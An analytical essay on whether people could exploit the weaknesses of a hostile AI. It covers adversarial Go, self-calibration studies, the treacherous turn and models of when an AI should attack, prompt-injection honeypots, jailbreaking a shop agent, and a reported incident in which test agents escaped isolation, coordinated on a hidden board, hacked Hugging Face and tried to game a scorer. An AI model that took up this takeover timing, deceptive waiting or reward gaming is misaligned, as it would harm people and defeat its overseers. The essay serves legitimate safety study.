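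An AI in an open-ended conflict would lack most of these advantages, so it would probably have more weaknesses than KataGo. It might have to read messages, images and network traffic that its opponents had prepared, and much of its training might have been on tasks where nobody was trying to defeat it.

But defenders would also have to find these weaknesses, and that could become harder. If removing the rules gave an AI ten times as many weaknesses but made the space to search a thousand times larger, someone searching at random would need about a hundred times as long to find one.

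Results from language models suggest that people can find an AI's weaknesses even when the number of possible inputs is practically unlimited. In the 2025 contest that Zou and colleagues described, contestants found ways to exploit every model, partly because people don't search at random. The agents in that contest had set tasks and couldn't withdraw, so the results are better evidence that weaknesses are common than that they would be useful in a conflict.

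### The spinning top

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, gave a reason to expect weaknesses like KataGo's to fade as players improve. They proposed that if all the strategies for a game people like to play were stacked from worst to best, the stack would be shaped like a spinning top. Its width at each height shows how many strategies beat one another in loops, as rock, paper and scissors do. The stack is widest among fairly weak strategies, where different styles counter one another, and narrows toward perfect play, where the more skillful player wins regardless of style.

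They found this shape in nine games. *JiangJun* (2023), a paper on a program that plays xiangqi, or Chinese chess, reports a similar pattern in more than 10,000 online matches, with loops much more common at middle ratings than at high or low ones.

Czarnecki and colleagues also proved that long games contain enormous loops. Two players can use their early moves as a code to announce their strategies while either can still win, then win or lose on purpose, so any pattern of who beats whom is possible. If each player can send n bits of information this way, the game has a loop of about 2ⁿ strategies. For tic-tac-toe, n is 5.58, which gives 47 strategies. For Go, n is at least 1,000, and for ten minutes of a video game like StarCraft, n is at least 36,000.

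A conflict without rules would let the two sides exchange even more information, so its loops should be longer still. This is little use to an exploiter, because most of the strategies in these loops are too weak for anyone to choose. The Go results conflict with the theory's other prediction, that loops are few at high skill. Wang and colleagues pointed out that if the theory were right, comparisons involving a program as strong as KataGo should be mostly transitive. Instead, KataGo beats human amateurs, who beat its adversary, which beats KataGo.

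The loop is especially awkward for the simplified version of the theory that Czarnecki and colleagues used in their proofs about training. This version sorts strategies into layers, with everything in a higher layer beating everything in a lower one, so all members of a loop must be in the same layer. If "beats" means winning most games, that layer contains KataGo, its adversary and Tony Wang, the novice who beat the adversary, so it must be wide.

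The spinning top could still be the right shape, because a perfect player has no weakness to exploit and so loops must disappear at the very top. The mistake was to assume that a program that beats every human must be near the top. The evidence also depends on whose games researchers examine. The xiangqi records came from people playing ordinary games online, and presumably none of them had spent thousands of GPU-days training to beat one particular opponent. Czarnecki and colleagues recognized part of the problem when they warned that training can produce highly exploitable programs and mentioned the exploits people had found in OpenAI Five.

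It's also doubtful that the theory applies to wars. Czarnecki and colleagues wanted to explain the games that people find engaging, and people lose interest in games where practice doesn't help, which is why hardly anyone plays rock-paper-scissors as a test of skill. Nobody chose the structure of war to make practice rewarding, so it may differ from the structure of those games.

### When better calculation stops helping

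In a 2022 essay, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argued that superior intelligence would matter less in the real world than in chess. They imagined a company with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers competing against a company with no humans. They expected AI to be excellent at engineering, where people can judge each piece of work when it's finished. They doubted that an AI chief executive would have much of an advantage, because a company's fortunes depend on the actions of many unpredictable people over several years.

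Their argument relies on chaos, in the technical sense that small differences grow until prediction becomes impossible. Better information then buys surprisingly little foresight:

$$\text{extra foresight} = \text{doubling time of errors} \times \log_2(\text{improvement in accuracy})$$

If errors double every week, a forecaster who starts with errors a thousand times smaller than a rival's can predict only about ten weeks further ahead.

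Barak and Edelman also cited army test scores for Swedish men. Chief executives of large companies had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average and doctors about 1.2, although the executives earned three times as much. They thought this suggested that long-term leadership depends less on raw intelligence. But executives of the smallest companies in the table had scored only 0.4 above average, so intelligence may well help people reach the top jobs or do them well.

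Barak and Edelman also argued that humans wouldn't fight unaided. A chess player can't consult a computer during a game, but in a conflict people would use every tool they had, including AI systems built for short, well-defined tasks. They thought people with these tools could match an AI pursuing its own long-term plans.

An AI might not need to see far ahead to win. If it could revise its plans within seconds, it might do very well even in a conflict that nobody could foresee, much as a driver who can't predict the traffic an hour from now still arrives by reacting to it. It could use the same short-term tools as humans, and it might coordinate better, since people lose a lot of time to slow communication and mistrust.

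Randomness doesn't always protect the weaker side. The poker AI Libratus had a small edge per hand, which added up to a clear win over many hands. Randomness would help humans more in a conflict that depended on a few large decisions than in one made up of thousands of small ones.

An unpredictable world would also spoil many human plans. Suppose an exploit works only if the AI reacts as expected twenty times in a row, and defenders predict each reaction correctly 95 percent of the time. The exploit will work only 36 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent for one that needs a single reaction. Long traps are practical in Go because the opponent has few ways to disrupt them.

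### Who gains

Having no fixed rules probably favors humans while they control the AI's computers, and favors the AI once it has substantial resources of its own. Intelligence helps a side think of moves outside the game, but making those moves also takes money, equipment, territory or legal authority. An AI on a few closely monitored machines would have little of this, however clever it was. Its opponents could cut the power, change its instructions or take a week to think.

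This only works if the AI can't act outside the game. Yudkowsky asked how confident anyone could reasonably be of having sealed a superintelligence inside a computer, even with very limited outputs and under the best conditions. He left open whether the upper limit was closer to 20 percent or 80 percent. Barak and Edelman were more hopeful about prevention, and suggested that AI tools could help people build many more systems with mathematical proofs of security.

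An AI with its own money, computers and human helpers would be in a much better position, because it could search for moves that nobody had listed and carry them out. Humans who had rehearsed an exploit would no longer know the AI's possible replies and could not count on meeting the situation they had practiced. The AI might well have more weaknesses than KataGo, but a long trap like the ring attack would be especially hard to use. An exploit would be more likely to work if it took one or two steps and targeted something the AI had to do under almost any plan, such as reading incoming data.

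## Would an AI know its weak spots and avoid them?

Unlike KataGo, an AI in an open-ended conflict might be able to avoid situations it handles badly, and then humans would never be able to use their exploit. But the AI would have to recognize the weakness, be free to choose where and when the contest takes place, and be able to wait without hurting its chances. If any of these conditions weren't met, it could still end up in a situation where the exploit works.

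### Does it know when it will fail?

KataGo did not recognize the positions that beat it as dangerous. It predicted an almost certain win in them, so it had no basis for avoiding them. Yet its predictions were good in ordinary play. Wang and colleagues compared its predictions with the actual results and found that, until the last 40 or 50 moves, the errors were much larger in games it lost to the adversary than in games against itself. A system's estimates can therefore be reliable on average but badly wrong in the situations an attacker creates.

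A hostile AI would probably have more in common with a language model than with KataGo, and researchers can ask a language model how likely it is to succeed. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) had models predict, before trying each of 1,140 short programming tasks, whether they would solve it. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most did better than chance at telling which tasks they would solve.

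The researchers also tested whether models learn from failure. They offered each model nine programming jobs in a row, which it could accept or decline, paying a dollar for each success and charging a dollar for each failure. They chose jobs so that the model could do about half of them. By the fifth job, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had learned to accept only about half, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and roughly broke even. Sonnet earned more mainly by accepting fewer jobs, as it got no better at identifying the ones it would fail. Despite its recent failures, every model still predicted that it would succeed more than half the time.

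On longer programming tasks, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Models that reason at length before acting did no better than the others.

More recent models have the same problem. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three models 100 difficult programming tasks, then had each model review its own solutions and estimate the chance that they were correct. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to choose 100 open conjectures in geometry that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling. After they excluded 13 that were already solved or badly stated, the model settled nine of the remaining 87.

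| Study | Model | Average predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaddour and colleagues | GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Kaddour and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Kaddour and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |
| Khaitan and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | 62% | 10% |

GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra settled 4 of the 17 conjectures it was most confident about (24 percent) and 5 of the other 70 (7 percent). So it had some idea of where it was strong, though it greatly overestimated how strong it was.

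It isn't clear that more capable models predict their own success more accurately. *Blind Spots* (2026) compared large and small models on tasks that involve typing commands into a computer. The best-calibrated model overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points and the worst, a small one, by 38. But Barkan and colleagues compared models within each developer's family and found that only the Claude models became less overconfident as they became more capable.

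An AI could correct its average overconfidence by lowering all its confidence estimates, without understanding its weaknesses. Kaddour and colleagues found that a simple statistical correction like this almost removed GPT-5.2-Codex's overconfidence. The correction can't make the model better at telling good solutions from bad ones, because it doesn't change how the model ranks them. An AI corrected this way would know how often it fails but not where, which might make it more cautious but wouldn't help it avoid a particular trap.

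An AI can also lose confidence without being able to tell which tasks it will fail. Claude Opus 4.5 became steadily less confident as it worked on its tasks, and by the three-quarter mark its average estimate of its chance of success was 17 percent, well below its true success rate. But its confidence had fallen slightly more on the tasks it went on to complete than on the ones it failed.

Asking a model to look for mistakes helped more. When Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewing model to search for bugs, it still rated 45 percent of failed solutions at least 70 percent likely to be correct, down from 72 percent.

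None of these studies included an opponent. An attacker would pick tasks the model was likely to misjudge, but the tasks in these studies, though hard, weren't chosen for that reason. Models are therefore probably worse at recognizing their exploitable weaknesses than the results suggest. But Barkan and colleagues warned that models' self-knowledge could improve rapidly, so the results are weak evidence about a much more advanced AI.

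### Noticing that something is strange

An AI might be able to avoid a weakness without understanding it if it could tell that a situation was unlike anything it had trained on, but this can be hard to tell. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2019), Eric Nalisnick and colleagues trained image models on photographs of animals and vehicles. Several of the models rated pictures of house numbers as more probable than photographs of the kind they had trained on.

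An attacker can also aim to avoid detection. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined ten methods for detecting deliberately misleading images and got past all ten by designing attacks with the detector in mind. This work is old and concerns image models, but the difficulty is general, because a detector is another program that attackers can study.

False alarms would be a problem too. Suppose one ordinary game of Go in a thousand contains a dangerous ring, and an alarm goes off in all of those games but also in 1 percent of the others. About ten of every eleven alarms would then be false. In a real conflict almost everything would be new, so an AI that retreated at every alarm would achieve very little. Its opponents could also set off the alarm on purpose.

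The AI's best option might be to attack an exact copy of itself, with full access to the weights. It could probably find many of its own flaws this way, but it couldn't be sure it had found them all. In Go, KataGo was still open to new attacks after nine rounds of attack and defense. The search would also take a lot of computing power, which an AI trying to stay hidden might not be able to use without someone noticing.

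### The mountain passes of Peru

Even an AI that knew its weaknesses might not be free to avoid them. This happened to both sides in the war in Peru in 1536. Spanish invaders led by Francisco Pizarro had taken Cuzco, the Inca capital, three years earlier and crowned Manco Inca as a puppet emperor. In May 1536, Manco rebelled and besieged the city.

Spanish horsemen were extremely hard for Inca foot soldiers to beat on flat ground. *The Siege of Cusco in 1536-7* (Cartwright, 2022) calls them "all but invincible". But Pizarro was in Lima, on the coast, and anyone he sent to relieve Cuzco had to cross the Andes.

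According to an uncredited account on the military history site Weapons and Warfare, Manco's general Quizo Yupanqui let Spanish columns enter a deep gorge, then blocked both ends and had his men roll boulders down from the slopes. They destroyed a column of seventy horsemen this way and then one of about sixty men, mostly on foot. Pizarro eventually lost four commanders and almost two hundred men.

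Francisco de Godoy, who was leading thirty more foot soldiers into the mountains, met a survivor of another lost party and turned back. He had recognized the danger and could avoid it, but only by leaving Cuzco without his men's help. The other columns had gone into the passes because the people they wanted to save were on the far side. An AI's aims could similarly force it into situations where it was vulnerable. If it needed a particular factory or people's cooperation, it would have to deal with whatever defenses people had prepared around them.

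Manco then ordered Quizo to destroy Lima, which stands on a coastal plain. According to the same account, Quizo was reluctant to fight on level ground without overwhelming numbers, and he spent July recruiting. When he reached the city, his army occupied the steep hills around it, where horses were useless. The Spaniards spent five days preparing to attack one of the hills. They built a wooden shield against falling rocks, but it was too heavy to carry.

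On the sixth day, Quizo led his men down into the city. Cavalry hidden in the streets charged, killing him and about forty other commanders, and his army soon withdrew into the mountains. If the account is right, Quizo knew his army's weakness. He lost because he had orders to destroy a city on ground that suited his enemy.

The 2007 South American Explorer article *Discovery* notes that the early colonial chroniclers of the siege of Lima often contradict one another, so the details are uncertain, and Quizo's private reasons are especially hard to know. Mountains didn't guarantee an Inca victory. In November 1533, an Inca army attacked Spanish troops at the mountain pass of Vilcaconga, and the Spaniards won, losing only six men. Terrain seems to have mattered a great deal in this war, but so did having good tactics for using it.

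Each side also found ways to make up for its weakness. According to HistoryNet, Manco's troops at Cuzco dug pits in the terraces and flooded flat land so that horses couldn't gallop. When Inca warriors toppled a wall onto Spanish horsemen in a narrow street, the Spaniards' native allies rescued the horsemen. An AI could likewise change the conditions of the conflict or leave the things it does badly to human helpers or other AI systems.

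Daniel Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020) used the conquistadors to argue that an AI could take over without first being more powerful than the rest of the world combined. He stressed that he isn't a historian and that the cases don't prove anything about AI. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that reading more history hadn't changed his overall opinion. Critics have replied that disease explains much of the Spaniards' success.

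The events of 1536 fit Kokotajlo's argument better than the hopeful one. The Incas found a serious weakness in a stronger opponent and exploited it several times, but they still lost the war. The Spaniards could stop sending men into the mountains and wait in Lima for help by sea. A hostile AI might have a similar refuge if it had copies on computers its opponents couldn't reach. Without such a refuge, it would be in a much worse position than Pizarro was.

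### Can it afford to wait?

Waiting helped the Spaniards in Peru, but Manco may have missed his best chance by waiting. Before the siege began, seventy Spanish horsemen left Cuzco to look for him, leaving only ten horses in the city. According to HistoryNet, the Incas would probably have overwhelmed the defenders if they had attacked then. Manco let the horsemen return and kept gathering troops, although his high priest urged him to attack at once. He had seen what Spanish cavalry could do and wanted overwhelming numbers. He eventually assembled at least 100,000 men, by HistoryNet's estimate, but the city held.

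In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known argument that a hostile AI would wait before turning on people. He called this a "treacherous turn". While the AI is weak, it behaves cooperatively, because people would shut it down or change it if they knew its real goals. It turns on them only when it is strong enough that they can't stop it. Waiting would also give the AI time to look for its own flaws. And if it cares about what happens over millions of years, a delay of a few years would hardly matter to it.

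But an AI might not have a few years. Its developers might replace it within months, retraining could change its goals, another AI could take over first, or people could get better at detecting hostile systems. Replacement would matter less to an AI that expected the next model to share its goals, because it could leave the job to that model.

A simple calculation shows how these pressures compare. Let w₀ be the AI's chance of winning if it attacks now, and w₁ its chance if it waits n months. Each month there is a probability h that it loses its opportunity for good, which it considers as bad as a defeat. If it has to choose between these two dates, waiting is better when

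$$(1 - h)^n \, w_1 > w_0$$

If waiting six months would raise an AI's chance of winning from 50 to 60 percent, it should wait only if the monthly risk is below about 3 percent. If waiting would raise its chance from 10 to 90 percent, it should wait even at a monthly risk of 30 percent. So an AI that is weak now and expects to grow quickly is the most likely to be patient, while one that is already fairly strong and has little more to gain should hurry.

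Waiting also requires an AI to know its own abilities. An AI that wants to seem harmless may try to score lower on tests than it could. Barkan and colleagues point out that it has to predict which questions it can answer in order to hit a particular score. If it is overconfident, it will deliberately fail too many questions and score lower than it meant to, perhaps low enough for its developers to notice.

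Humans would probably have a better chance of using an exploit against an AI that had to hurry, because it would have had less time to test itself and might have to compete in situations it would rather avoid.

### When doubt keeps the peace

An AI's beliefs about its weaknesses affect how much humans can gain from them. An AI that knows about a specific flaw can fix it or plan around it. Humans may still benefit if planning around the flaw seriously hinders the AI, as they would if the AI had to stay away from something it wanted.

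Humans can surprise an AI that suspects nothing, as the Spaniards surprised the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532. Kokotajlo's essay recounts that Pizarro arrived in Inca territory that year with 168 soldiers. Atahualpa had a large army nearby but let the Spaniards reach the town of Cajamarca, where they captured him in a surprise attack, according to EBSCO's *Pizarro Conquers the Incas in Peru*.

An AI might also suspect that it has flaws it hasn't found, and that suspicion could deter it from attacking. Suppose it values victory at 100, peace at 40 and defeat at 0. An attack that succeeds with probability p is worth 100p on average, so the AI attacks only if it thinks its chance of winning is above 40 percent.

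Now suppose it would have a 50 percent chance if humans had no exploit. Let q be the probability it gives to humans having an exploit that it doesn't know about and that would certainly defeat it. Its overall chance of winning is then 0.5(1 − q), and it keeps the peace if

$$0.5(1 - q) < 0.4 \quad \text{or} \quad q > 0.2$$

A belief above 20 percent is therefore enough to prevent the attack, whether or not the exploit exists. The belief required depends on how good the AI's chances are otherwise and on how much it values peace:

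| Chance of winning if there is no exploit | Peace worth 10 | Peace worth 40 | Peace worth 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 20% | No attack anyway |
| 80% | 88% | 50% | 13% |
| 95% | 89% | 58% | 26% |

An AI that expects its developers to delete it soon might value peace at only 10. With a 50 percent chance of winning, it would attack unless it saw at least an 80 percent chance that an unknown exploit would defeat it. The pressures that might rush an AI into fighting where it is weak therefore also make it much harder to deter. Humans might do better by making peace more attractive than by making the AI more afraid. For an AI with an 80 percent chance of winning, raising the value of peace from 40 to 70 lowers the chance of a defeating exploit needed to deter it from 50 to 13 percent.

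The calculation assumes that the AI chooses whatever gives it the highest average payoff. Barkan and colleagues' results partly support this, because the models' decisions about which jobs to accept were roughly rational given their own estimates of their chances. But those estimates were too optimistic. An AI with a 30 percent chance of winning might think it had a 60 percent chance. Peace would be the better choice for it, but it would attack and probably lose, after doing a great deal of damage.

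However, many of the larger models were reluctant to take risks and turned down far more jobs when their confidence dropped slightly. A cautious AI would need better odds than 40 percent before it attacked.

Deterrence could also wear off. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 30 percent chance that humans have a fatal exploit, so it keeps the peace and uses the time to test itself. If the flaw exists, its tests have a 50 percent chance of finding it. They find nothing. The probability that the flaw exists is then

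$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.5}{0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.7} \approx 0.18$$

This is below 20 percent, so the AI attacks. It might still have the flaw. KataGo misjudged rings of stones, and years of self-play did not expose the problem.

The same weakness can't fully provide both deterrence and surprise, because the AI has to doubt itself to be deterred and be overconfident to be surprised. In the original example, an AI with more than 20 percent doubt doesn't attack, so humans never use the exploit. If it has less doubt, it attacks, and humans may be able to surprise it, but the exploit hasn't prevented a war.

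If the AI's doubt is 15 percent, it attacks even though it suspects that something might go wrong, and the exploit may still work because the AI doesn't know what to guard against. But it would probably take precautions, such as keeping some copies out of the fight, which would reduce the damage the exploit could do.

Humans who wanted to deter an AI would have trouble convincing it that they had an exploit. Anyone can claim to have one, and a demonstration would show the AI what to fix. They could demonstrate one exploit to suggest that they had others, but they would lose the one they revealed. Published research might make their claim more believable, since an AI that had read about the failed defenses in Go would have good reason to suspect that it had similar flaws. But it might not draw that conclusion. The models in Barkan and colleagues' experiment kept overestimating themselves even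 after failing repeatedly.

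## What has happened when people opposed AI agents outside games?

Nobody has had to fight an AI that was trying to take over, so the closest evidence comes from smaller contests. People have tricked AI agents that ran a shop, evaded an AI detection system, and defended computer networks against AI intruders. How closely each case resembles the conflict in the hopeful argument depends on whether people could keep trying, whether the AI could decline the contest or move it elsewhere, who noticed the weakness, and whether the weakness decided the outcome.

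### A shopkeeper that wanted to please

In 2025, Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents on realistic tasks, built the system. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers over Slack.

The customers were Anthropic employees, who immediately tried to make the agent misbehave. It refused to order sensitive items or explain how to make harmful substances. But Anthropic reports that employees talked it into issuing many discount codes and giving away items, from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. Its steepest loss came from buying a lot of metal cubes and selling them for less than it had paid.

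Claudius could repeat a mistake even after someone had explained it. One employee asked why it offered a 25 percent staff discount when 99 percent of its customers were staff. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, better tools and a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. The shop now rarely had a week when it lost money. One of the most useful changes was making Claudius check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. The chief executive was less useful, denying more than a hundred requests to go easy on customers but approving about eight times as many. It ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots, a problem that could affect any plan to have one AI check another.

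The shop also did better because employees got tired of asking for discounts and moved on to other tricks. When Claudius held a vote on the chief executive's name, one employee claimed that everyone in his part of the organization had voted for one option, and Claudius believed him. In Latent Space's *Reality*, a podcast interview, Andon's founders recalled that someone else had convinced Claudius that every Apple employee supported his suggestion, which gave the suggestion 164,000 votes. Claudius eventually confused choosing a name with choosing a chief executive and announced that a human employee had won the job. The people running the experiment had to take back control.

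### The newsroom's turn

In late 2025, Anthropic also lent the shop to the Wall Street Journal, where nearly 70 journalists could message it. The reporter Joanna Stern described the results in an article republished by To Vima, a Greek newspaper.

The older version of Claudius was strict at first. Then Katherine Long, an investigative reporter, spent hours and more than 140 messages persuading it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it made everything free for what was meant to be a day. When her colleague Rob Barry told Claudius that it was breaking a company rule, which he had made up, and demanded that it stop charging, it set every price to zero.

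Claudius also approved buying a PlayStation 5, a live fish and some wine, and gave them all away. It started with $1,000, according to Slashdot's summary of the story, *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*. Stern reported that it was soon more than $1,000 in the red, though the newspaper later returned the PlayStation.

After a week, the newsroom got the improved version, with Sonnet 4.5 and the chief executive. It rejected price cuts for a while. Long then produced forged company papers, including minutes of a board meeting that had supposedly suspended the chief executive's authority and all for-profit sales. Claudius passed this on to the chief executive, which gave in after the two agents discussed it, and everything was free again.

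Anthropic and Andon said Claudius might have lost track of its goals because its record of instructions and conversations had grown so long. Anthropic also said the model had fewer safeguards than the models it provides to customers.

The shop supports the hopeful argument in one important way, because employees and journalists found these weaknesses just by talking to the agent, whereas finding KataGo's took thousands of GPU-days of search. The weaknesses were also serious enough to ruin the newsroom's shop. But people could try as often as they liked and lost nothing when an attempt failed, and Claudius had to keep dealing with customers who had already tricked it.

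An AI that wanted to defeat people probably wouldn't share the shop's main weakness, which was handing over resources because someone asked. Anthropic suspected that many of the shop's problems came from training the models to be helpful. The forged board papers are more relevant to a hostile AI, since an AI with almost any goal has to decide which documents to believe.

Newer models seem to be less generous. Andon's founders said in 2026 that Claudius, running on a later model, had become better at not quoting prices that were too low. In a simulated contest between AI-run shops, Claude Opus 5 paid only $8.54 in refunds over six runs, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. In one run it reasoned that it could save money by ignoring refund emails, because there was no clear penalty. Practicing on the 2025 shopkeeper would have taught someone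 little about how to beat Opus 5. But the customers in that contest were simulated, and Andon's founders had found that real people did things their simulations hadn't prepared the agents for, so a good forgery might still fool Opus 5.

### Eight Marines and a cardboard box

The US military had a similar experience with a system that nobody had trained to be helpful. Paul Scharre, a defense analyst and former soldier, describes it in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). Engineers working for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent six days with a group of Marines, training a robot's detection system to recognize people. On the seventh day, they put the robot in the middle of a traffic circle and challenged eight Marines to approach from a distance and touch it without being detected.

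All eight people evaded the system because it had learned to recognize people walking, and none of them looked like a person walking. Two somersaulted for 300 meters. Two more hid under a cardboard box, giggling the whole way. Another walked up disguised as a fir tree, using branches stripped from one.

The Marines succeeded on their first attempt, without a copy of the system to practice on. They had watched the engineers train it for six days, so they knew what it had seen and could do something it hadn't. An AI's developer would have the same advantage from its training records. The robot couldn't leave the traffic circle or ask anyone why a box was moving, and the Marines' tricks entirely decided the outcome of the test.

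Eight successes in eight attempts are consistent with a true success rate of about 70 percent, and the attempts weren't independent because some of the Marines worked in pairs. A human guard would have noticed all of them. The engineers could easily have fixed the weakness by adding somersaults and boxes to the training data, but the next group of Marines would presumably have found a different method.

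### False information for AI intruders

A defender on a computer network can influence an AI attacker without seeking it out, because the attacker connects to the defender's machines and reads what it finds there. Dario Pasquini, Evgenios Kornaropoulos and Giuseppe Ateniese used this in *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (2024). Their system sets up decoys that look like vulnerable services. When an automated intruder connects to one, the decoy replies with text that a language model is likely to treat as an instruction.

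The planted text could send the intruder on an endless search, wasting its time and the attacker's money, or lead it to expose the attacker's own computer. The researchers reported that their defenses worked more than 95 percent of the time. *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, a 2025 paper by Daniel Ayzenshteyn, Roy Weiss and Yisroel Mirsky, presented a broader set of these defenses, including ways to hide valuable material from an AI intruder and to reveal that the intruder is an AI.

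An intruder has to examine a network to attack it, so it can't avoid this weakness by refusing to read. It can choose a different network, but only if it realizes that this one contains decoys. The defenders in these experiments could test their text repeatedly beforehand against agents similar to the ones they would face. In a real attack, a defender would have to plant the text in advance and hope that it worked on whichever model the attacker used.

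The 95 percent figure is probably much too high for today's best models, which have become far better at ignoring instructions hidden in what they read. False facts may remain effective for longer than false instructions. A model can learn never to take orders from a file, but it still needs the information in files to do its job. It would have to check each fact, which would slow its attack and make it easier to notice.

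### Spies whose AI made things up

An AI intruder can also mislead itself. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to attack about thirty organizations and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic believed the hackers were working for the Chinese state. It estimated that the AI had done 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in only for a few important decisions.

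Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes fabricated data. For example, it claimed to have login details that didn't work and presented public information as a secret discovery. The hackers therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic described as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

This helped the defenders, but they couldn't have planned on it, because they didn't know about the weakness and had no way to make Claude fabricate something at a useful moment. It slowed the attackers but didn't decide the outcome, since they could try again. Anthropic ended Claude's part in the campaign by banning the accounts, which it could do because the attackers were using a model that ran on Anthropic's computers.

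The hackers used a rehearsed exploit of their own, persuading Claude to take part by telling it that it was doing legitimate tests for a security company. People can therefore use an AI's weaknesses to turn it against other people, and anyone who expects such weaknesses to protect humanity should take these cases into account.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The largest case happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into part of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody had told them to attack it. OpenAI was testing how well the agents could exploit security flaws and had left off some of the safeguards that its public models have.

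OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on a shared message board, and about 700 joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The investigators, from the AI safety organizations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and counted more than 70,000 messages and files from less than a week.

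OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026).

| Date | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet | The news didn't reach the leaders who handled the July 5 alert |
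| June 27 | An alert led responders to the security test and its message board | On-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop |
| July 5 | A second alert followed an outage that the agents had caused | OpenAI took the affected service offline, canceled the agents' credentials and rebuilt it |
| July 19 | A third alert flagged unusual account activity | OpenAI began stopping the tests and started a wider investigation |

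The intrusion into Hugging Face took place from July 11 to 13, two weeks after the June alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. Monitoring had detected the activity, but the people who saw the alerts didn't understand how serious it was. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response in early July didn't know about the message board or understand the significance of agents communicating.

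The repairs of July 5 also show that a partial success may achieve little. The defenders wiped the message board by accident during the repairs. OpenAI resumed its security tests on July 7, and by July 8 the agents had built another board.

### How Hugging Face and OpenAI stopped it

Hugging Face detected the attack with its own monitoring system, which uses language models to separate serious warnings from everyday noise. Several warnings together revealed the intrusion. The company closed the flaws that had let the agents in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It then changed its alarms so that a serious one would reach a person within minutes on any day. The attack had taken place over a weekend, so the old arrangement may have delayed the company's response.

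The defenders also needed AI to understand what had happened. The attackers had left more than 17,000 recorded events, some of them decoys. Hugging Face first gave the records to leading commercial models, but their safety systems blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers. It switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. As Barak and Edelman expected, people used AI tools in this conflict, but the defenders were lucky to have a suitable one they could use without anyone's permission.

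OpenAI and Hugging Face took several days to realize they were dealing with the same attack. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. On July 20, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials that OpenAI had found in its own investigation, and learned that Hugging Face had already canceled them. OpenAI made the connection then, according to programmer Simon Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. By that time, OpenAI's agents had also been attacking OpenAI's own research systems for about a week, and had gained administrator access to one of its computing clusters on July 19.

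It isn't clear how much the defenders did to end the attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents' runs ended early on July 12, and Wijk and colleagues don't know why. Activity on the message board had dropped sharply by the end of the next day. The ending was clearer at OpenAI, which owned the computers and could stop the tests. It later locked away the weights of the model mainly responsible.

### A mistake nobody used

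The agents in the Hugging Face attack had a serious weakness that nobody exploited. They were trying to get passing scores on test tasks that were often impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

The agents had quickly found a way to cheat that would have given them a passing score. But they had read a paper about the test and concluded that the automated scorer would also check how they got each answer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the scorer. OpenAI's version didn't include that check, so hundreds of agents spent days on an attack that couldn't improve their scores.

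A false belief taken from a public document therefore controlled what a large group of capable agents did. This was an accident, but it supports the idea that false facts might work as a defense even against agents that are good at finding security flaws. It also shows the danger of this defense, since the false belief sent the agents toward an innocent company.

The message board was another possible target. A defender who had found it could have posted an order to stop, since agents sometimes adopted goals from other agents without much suspicion. One hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems until another posted a message telling it to go ahead and giving it six minutes. Agents also told one another to hold off while someone prepared the next step, and many obeyed.

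Nobody knows whether a fake order would have worked. One agent complained that others had ignored its requests to pause, and agents that detected a fake order might have become more careful. But it would have been a real exploit in an open-ended setting. The defenders would have needed only access to the board and an understanding of how the agents used it, not a stronger AI. OpenAI's responders had found the earlier board in June and might have learned a lot by studying it. The opportunity would have lasted for days, but not for months.

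### A reviewer who refused

Sometimes a person can stop an agent just by rejecting its work. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI, a human maintainer, one of the people who decide which changes go into a software project, rejected an agent's malicious code.

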